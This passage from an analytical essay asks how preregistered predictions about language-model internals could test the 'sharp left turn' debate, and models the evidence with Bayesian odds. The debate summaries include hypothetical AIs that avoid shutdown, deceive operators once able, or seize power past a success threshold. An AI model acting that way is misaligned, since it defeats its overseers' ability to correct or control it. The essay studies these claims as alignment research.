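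The platform would also trace the assumptions behind each claim. If a measure later proved faulty, the platform would warn readers of every claim that depended on it. Over time, users would develop guidelines from experience, such as testing a method on a random network or reporting the cases where it fails.

Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidelines that can be revised, in response to the complaint that it is too early for standards. They answer the complaint that methods change too fast by arguing that some general approaches, such as overwriting activations to see what changes, are likely to last. Both replies would also support registering predictions about simple, well-established measures.

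Continuous review would not replace registration, because it mostly examines claims after researchers have made them. Lan and colleagues imagine a medical study in which researchers identify the components that lead a model to label a patient's symptoms as urgent. An auditor notices that they measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditor compares the model's score for "urgent" with its score for "not urgent", several of those components have little effect or the opposite effect. The auditor tells the researchers to repeat the study with preregistered measures. Reviewers could have caught the mistake before the experiment if they had seen the plan.

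The platform could still make registration more worthwhile. Researchers could post predictions there, and others could object to an easy pass mark or a doubtful measure before the test. Researchers could also report failed predictions there instead of only in an appendix, and whoever tested them would get credit. The platform would also collect the disputes over methods that people need to know about when choosing a measure.

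The system that Lan and colleagues describe is still only a proposal. They acknowledge that it depends on active users, whom they have not yet recruited, and that exhaustive checks may be too expensive for the largest models. It also would not give outsiders access to closed models. Researchers who work with open-weight models can already register predictions in a public registry.

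## What record of success should persuade someone who expects discontinuity

Suppose researchers start registering predictions about the internals of larger models, and most succeed. How much this should persuade someone who expects an abrupt change depends on what that person thought would happen. The best-known people who expect such a change have written a lot about it, but mostly about the goals of AI systems and seldom about circuits.

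### The case for a break

The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* defines the term as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalise across many domains while its earlier alignment properties fail to. An AI is aligned, roughly, if it pursues the goals its developers intended. The phrase comes from Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some team to build an AI that can master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He argues that many kinds of training push towards general competence because they teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, but that nothing comparable pushes an AI towards the goals its developers intended.

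Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from the game, and answers moral questions well, so the company decides alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable. What it learned about reasoning still works, but it starts to avoid being shut down.

The main evidence for such a discontinuity is evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same argument in his "List of Lethalities". He adds that people still seemed well adapted to leaving descendants after they began farming, and that this changed only when a burst of technology upset many things at once.

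Yudkowsky also argues that some problems will not show up in weaker systems. An AI gains nothing by trying to deceive its operators until it understands enough to do it. If deception comes about midway in the order in which such problems appear, then about half of them will appear only after deception does. He expects little help from interpretability, because attention graphs do not show whether a transformer is planning to kill anyone, and catching a medium-strength system planning this would not tell people how to build a stronger one that doesn't.

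Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to a claim about mechanisms in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "After" is the period when it could. They expect the internals of later AIs to differ from those researchers have studied, so they think anyone who applies lessons from the earlier systems is relying on an "untested theory of how minds change between the Before and the After".

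Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* (May 2026) compares the problem to the loss of the Mars Observer, a space probe launched in 1992. NASA's engineers had learned from earlier probes, could test parts in a vacuum chamber and knew the relevant physics. They still lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had built up in its pipes over eleven months in space. Yudkowsky thinks AI that is unsafe to test will differ from AI that is safe to test much more than space differs from a test chamber.

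### Replies from people who expect continuity

Several replies criticise the analogy with evolution. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, lists one by Quintin Pope whose title denies that evolution provides any evidence for a sharp left turn. A commenter on Soares's post points out that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas some AI systems learn a world model, a goal and a plan separately. The commenter thinks this should help alignment carry over, but doubts it would help enough. Another commenter asks why competence and the stubborn pursuit of goals should arrive together, even if they share an underlying structure. Matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, but learning to harness energy did not let people produce matter in bulk.

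One positive argument that alignment generalises well is that an AI robustly motivated to be obedient can apply that motivation in many unfamiliar situations. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* raises the opposing worry that the AI may have learned a different motive that only looks like obedience during training.

The fullest case for gradual change appears in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, where an alignment researcher objects to the idea of a single decisive day. Developers release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with longer tasks. The researcher expects that if alignment methods were failing, people would see larger and larger failures long before one that killed everybody. The researcher does not believe that a method could work one day and fail completely after one more 16-hour training run.

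The other side replied that continuous movement from Before to After doesn't remove the need to generalise from one to the other. An AI that cannot win a fight has a reason to behave well that a stronger AI lacks. This reply is correct but incomplete. For example, an AI that would seize power only if its chance of success were above 90% would change its behaviour abruptly as that chance rose smoothly from 89% to 91%.

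But the example also shows that behaviour can change abruptly without a change of mechanism. The same circuit could estimate success throughout, with only its output changing. Someone could therefore accept that mechanisms are continuous and still expect a sharp left turn. In that case, finding the circuit in a smaller model would be especially valuable, because researchers could work out what it would do with a different input.

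In a reply to *Irretrievability*, Sam Marks accepts that each level of capability carries some risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks work on weaker systems can substantially change that risk, depending partly on how similar they are to the stronger ones. Another commenter said the remaining disagreement is about how much of what is learned from weaker systems transfers to stronger ones. Yudkowsky does not claim that nothing transfers. Registered predictions would be one way to measure how much knowledge of mechanisms does.

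### Where the break might be

"Mechanisms change abruptly" can mean at least three different things, and a successful prediction counts differently against each.

The easiest view to test is that any sizeable increase in scale might replace the mechanisms researchers have found, because the increase could be one between two models that are already public. None of the texts above argues for exactly this, but it is a natural worry for anyone who knows that induction heads appear in two-layer transformers but not in one-layer ones.

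Soares's view is closer to a break at a stated capability. He has in mind the kind of general intelligence that separates people from chimpanzees, which he thinks would make an AI dangerous. He says he does not mean that the AI must start improving itself. But he names no test for when an AI has this kind of intelligence, so people can disagree about whether a given model is past the threshold, and they are likely to do so after seeing whether the prediction succeeded.

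The book defines After as the time when an AI is able to kill everyone. No such AI has existed, so every experiment so far took place Before, and by this definition the break lies beyond every system yet built. Yudkowsky uses a comparison with the Mars Observer to argue that any test people could survive failing also takes place Before.

### What each side has said would change its mind

Soares responds to the charge that his view cannot be falsified. He says in advance that he would not count it as evidence against his view if language models learned to answer moral questions as well as other questions, because he expects AI systems to improve on such measures before the sharp left turn. He grants that "technical understanding of intelligence could undermine my 'sharp left turn' model". AI passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn could also change his mind, but he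 describes these thresholds only as "hopefully-I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it". A full superintelligence that made no such turn would convince him too, though too late to be useful. He admits that people who are sceptical of his view now are "liable to remain skeptical until it's too late", because he expects little further warning.

Soares makes a commitment by saying in advance what would not count as evidence, since he can't later claim bad scores on moral questions as support for his view. But his description of what would count is too vague to score.

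In the discussion of the *non-review*, the alignment researcher asked what evidence from current AIs would change the other side's expectations. One commenter suggested either a near-zero failure rate on safety tests within a model's abilities, such as never lying in its written reasoning and never deleting whole codebases, or "full human interpretability of GPT-2 Small". Either would make the developers' case more plausible but probably wouldn't change the commenter's overall view. Another participant warned that researchers who try to drive failure rates to zero will mistake falling rates for progress.

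People who expect continuity have been no more precise. The alignment researcher conceded that superintelligence might require methods completely different from scaling up current models. In that case, the researcher would expect superintelligence later and consider current development less risky, but that would be a change of mind more about timing than about continuity. William MacAskill, a philosopher who criticised the book, denied in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that he thinks all will be well as long as capability trends hold. Christiano's numbers for his Olympiad bet are still the best example from either side of someone saying how much a result would change his view.

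Yudkowsky's Manifold market on unfamiliar patterns in language models is the closest thing to a dated prediction about model internals from someone who expects discontinuity. He wrote it to assert that nobody would find such a pattern by the end of 2026, but he does not say in the description how much a "yes" would change his other views.

### Turning results into odds

Odds compare the probability of one hypothesis with that of its rival. If someone gives continuity a 5% chance and discontinuity 95%, the odds are 1 to 19. Bayes' theorem gives a simple rule for updating them, where $C$ is continuity, $D$ is discontinuity and $E$ is a result:

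$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid D)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, how probable the result was under continuity divided by how probable it was under discontinuity. If several results are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose each prediction succeeds with probability $p$ under continuity and $q$ under discontinuity. After $k$ successes in $n$ predictions, the prior odds are multiplied by

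$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right)^{n-k}$$

The record favours neither hypothesis when this product equals 1. Taking logarithms and solving for $k/n$ gives the break-even success rate:

$$r = \frac{\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}{\ln\frac{p}{q}+\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}$$

The table shows this for two invented cases. Even most sceptics expect the safe predictions to succeed, but they would be surprised if the risky ones did.

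| | Safe predictions | Risky predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success under continuity | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of success under discontinuity | 60% | 10% |
| A success multiplies the odds by | 1.5 | 7 |
| A failure multiplies the odds by | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Break-even success rate | 77% | 36% |
| Predictions needed to move a sceptic from 5% to 50% | About 13, if 90% succeed | About 3, if 70% succeed |

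Raising the odds from 1:19 to even means multiplying them by 19, or adding $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ to their logarithm. At a 90% success rate, a safe prediction adds $0.9\ln 1.5 + 0.1\ln 0.25 \approx 0.226$ on average, so it takes about 13 of them. At a 70% success rate, a risky prediction adds about 1.03 on average, so about three are enough.

These are averages, but a real record has a whole number of successes. With safe predictions, 12 successes in 13 would raise the sceptic's probability from 5% to 63%, but 11 in 13 would raise it only to 22%, because each failure cancels more than three successes. Disputes over how to score one borderline result, such as those over Casper's forecasts, could therefore decide whether the record is persuasive.

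No single success rate should persuade everyone, because the same rate can count for or against continuity depending on how risky the predictions were. Suppose six of ten predictions succeed. If the predictions were safe, continuity implied nine successes, so the record divides the odds on continuity by about 22. If they were risky, the record multiplies those odds by more than 1,400.

Omitting failures weakens the evidence just as much. Suppose a group reports eight safe predictions, all successful, which would raise the sceptic's confidence from 5% to 57%. If the group also made four predictions that failed and left them out, the full record would lower the sceptic's confidence to about 0.5%. Choi points out that Maher's idea of a reliable method can apply to a laboratory or a whole discipline as well as to one researcher. For interpretability, the relevant record might be everyone's predictions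 about larger models, including those from groups that gave up.

### Two successes in four

*Natural Ungrokking* contains the only registered predictions so far that extend from a small language model to several larger public ones, and two of the four passed. This 50% pass rate lies between the break-even rates for safe and risky predictions. If the predictions were safe, the record multiplies the odds on continuity by $1.5^2 \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.14$, which lowers a 5% probability of continuity to 0.7%. If they were risky, it multiplies the odds by $7^2 \times (1/3)^2 \approx 5.4$, which raises the same 5% to 22%.

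The four predictions were probably not equally risky, either. One of the successes was that smaller models would lose the rule more completely, which many people on both sides would have expected. The two failures concerned how far the smallest model would fall and which cases would be borderline, which were harder to predict. Suppose the two successful predictions had 90% and 80% chances of coming true under continuity, and 80% and 60% under discontinuity. Suppose the two failed predictions each had a 50% chance of coming true under continuity, and 20% and 25% chances under discontinuity. The record then multiplies the odds of continuity by 0.63, which is weak evidence against it.

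Neither side wrote down these probabilities before the test, so anyone can now choose values that give the answer they prefer. More importantly, the predictions were about behaviour, which can change smoothly on either view, so the likelihood ratios for mechanisms may all be close to 1. The record should hardly change anyone's mind about whether circuits carry over.

### Predictions that succeed or fail together

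The figure of 13 predictions assumes that they are independent. Thirteen predictions about heads that were trained together in one model are not. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household give similar answers. If $n$ results have an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

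independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 13 predictions are worth $13/3.4$, or roughly four. A 90% success rate would then move the sceptic from 5% to only about 11%. Adding more predictions about the same model would not help much, since the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is five here. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it gives only a rough discount for likelihood ratios.

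The discount can be far larger, depending on why the sceptic expects failures. Suppose a prediction has a 90% chance of success if no break lies between the small model and the large one, and a 10% chance if one does. A sceptic who puts the chance of a break in that interval at 37.5% will give each prediction a 60% chance overall:

$$0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.1 = 0.6$$

This matches the safe case in the table, but the predictions now share a cause of failure. If the first few succeed, the sceptic concludes that the break isn't in this interval and expects the rest to succeed too. Thirteen independent successes would multiply the odds by 195, but these thirteen can multiply them by at most $1/0.625$, or 1.6, which raises the sceptic's probability from 5% to 8%.

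To persuade someone who expects discontinuity, researchers should make a few predictions about each of many models of increasing size, rather than many predictions about one model, because each increase in size is another chance for a discontinuity to appear. Including models from different developers would also help, because they are less likely to share a quirk of training.

### What twenty out of twenty leaves open

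A perfect record can settle the argument over continuity and still leave a lot of room for failure. Suppose 20 independent predictions all succeed. If the true failure rate were $f$, the chance of that would be $(1-f)^{20}$. This falls to 5% when

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

The data are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering this upper limit to below 5% would take 59 successes without a failure, and to below 1% would take 299.

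If these were safe predictions, the same 20 successes would multiply the odds by about 3,300 and raise the sceptic's credence in continuity from 5% to over 99%. The sceptic could then accept that mechanisms usually carry over and still refuse to rely on any particular one doing so, because even under continuity one prediction in ten would be expected to fail. That failure rate matters to Yudkowsky's argument, in which one unnoticed failure in a powerful enough system could be fatal.

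The 14% limit also holds only if the next prediction resembles the previous twenty. The two sides disagree about whether a prediction about a much larger model would resemble them.

### When no available test can reach the break

If someone expects the break only beyond every system yet built, a prediction about an existing model is equally likely to succeed whether or not they are right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, however many predictions succeed. The table compares the versions, using invented chances of success of 90% when no break is in the way and 10% when one is.

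| Where the sceptic puts the break | Chance of success under discontinuity | A success multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with a 37.5% chance that it lies between the two models | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| At a stated capability that the larger model has reached | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| At a stated capability that the larger model has not reached | 90% | 1 | 1 |
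| Beyond every system yet built | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a good analogy for the last row. Suppose aliens had promised people great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and threatened to destroy them if they failed. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws could have pointed to a huge number of correct predictions, but these successes were all at ordinary speeds and were equally likely under Newton's theory and Einstein's. The delivery would still have failed, because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light, and the only warnings were small anomalies such as an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

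Most sceptics presumably give some weight to more than one version of discontinuity, which limits how far a record of success can persuade them. Suppose someone gives continuity 5%, a break within the range that researchers can test 35%, and a break beyond it 60%. A long and varied record of success could practically eliminate the 35%. The remaining probability would be shared in the ratio 5 to 60, so continuity would rise to at most $5/65$, or 7.7%, however long the record became.

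Someone who expects a discontinuity only beyond current systems cannot cite a failed prediction about an existing model as support, because the failure was just as likely if there is no discontinuity. A sceptic who places the discontinuity just above today's models, then moves it up each time a prediction succeeds, is fitting their view to the data, just like a researcher who decides what counts as a match after seeing the results. Preregistration can expose this if sceptics also write down where they expect the discontinuity.

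A theory of why mechanisms change could persuade someone who expects discontinuity, which a list of successes cannot do. Researchers already know of some abrupt changes in small models, such as the formation of induction heads during training. If a theory correctly predicted in advance the model size or training stage at which each of several such changes would occur, its predictions about larger systems would deserve some weight even before anyone could test them, whether or not it predicted a break. Such a theory would be a small part of the "technical understanding of intelligence" that Soares says could change his mind. It might still fail outside the range where people had tested it, as Newton's did, but sceptics could challenge its specific assumptions.

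### A registration for one mechanism

Testing a mechanism can at least provide evidence about whether there is a break between existing models. Induction heads are a poor choice because many sceptics already expect them to persist. *Natural Ungrokking* offers a less familiar candidate. In its small models, one attention head accounted for most of the preference for "she" after a girl's name where the pronoun rule survived, and no head dominated where the rule was lost. This finding was exploratory, and nobody has yet tested it as a prediction.

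The larger model could be the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest Pythia model in that study. It probably follows the pronoun rule, since the Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more did not lose it. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Part | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A few attention heads carry a name's gender to the position where the model predicts the pronoun |
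| Model | The final weights of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, identified by the hash of the file; nobody on the team has examined its heads on pronoun prompts |
| Prompts | 400 sentence openings, each in one version with a girl's name and one with a boy's; 200 for choosing the heads and 200 for the test |
| Measure | The gender effect is the log-probability of "she" minus that of "he" after a girl's name, less the same difference after a boy's name. The score is the share of this effect that disappears when the team replaces the outputs of five heads with their averages over all the test prompts |
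| Choice of heads | The five that contribute most to the gender effect on the first 200 openings, according to code filed with the plan |
| Pass mark | The effect falls by at least 50% |
| Falsifier | The effect falls by less than 20% |
| Validity checks | The code finds the known head in the small models; the intact large model has a gender effect of at least 1 nat; the ablation lowers accuracy on unrelated grammar items by no more than 5 percentage points |
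| If a check fails | The prediction goes unscored, and the team publishes the result anyway |
| Commitment | Plan, prompts and code go to a public registry before the run; a named outsider scores the result by an agreed date |

Subtracting the result for boys' names removes any general preference for "he", which would otherwise hide part of the effect. Using separate prompts to choose and test the heads prevents the team from picking five that matter only by luck. The prediction specifies a procedure for finding the heads because their positions vary even between small models that differ only in random seed. It also allows five heads instead of one, since a model with many more heads may spread the computation across several.

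The plan measures the heads' effect separately from whether the model follows the rule, because one can change without the other. In the small-model study, after supporting sentences were added to web text, ablating the strongest head reduced the model's performance by 1.4 to 1.9 nats, about twice as much as without the sentences. The mechanism had partly re-formed, but the model still did not recover the rule.

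Both sides would have to agree beforehand that five heads passing this test count as the same mechanism as one head in a small model. They should also discuss likely excuses for a failure. For example, other heads might take over when the team ablates the first five, and the effect would then fall less than the hypothesis implies. If supporters of continuity think this is likely, they should lower their probability of a pass now.

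Each side then gives a probability for every scored outcome, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional forecasts. These probabilities also provide a formula for combining the results, which Cogitate lacked. Here the sceptic expects a break anywhere, and a supporter of continuity starts at 90%.

| Fall in the gender effect | Probability under continuity | Probability under discontinuity | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic moves from 5% to | Supporter moves from 90% to |
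|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more (pass) | 60% | 20% | 3 | 14% | 96% |
| From 20% to just under 50% | 25% | 30% | 0.83 | 4% | 88% |
| Less than 20% (falsifier) | 15% | 50% | 0.3 | 1.6% | 73% |

Someone who expects the discontinuity only beyond current systems would put 60%, 25% and 15% in both probability columns. Both sides would then know, before running the test, that its result could not change that person's mind. A sceptic who thinks pronoun heads are too simple to change might enter nearly the same numbers, and should be asked to name a mechanism more likely to change.

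One pass would leave the sceptic at 14%, still strongly expecting discontinuity. If the same plan passed in three models different enough to count as independent, the odds would rise by a factor of 27 and the sceptic would reach 59%. Two passes and one clear failure would leave the sceptic at 12%.
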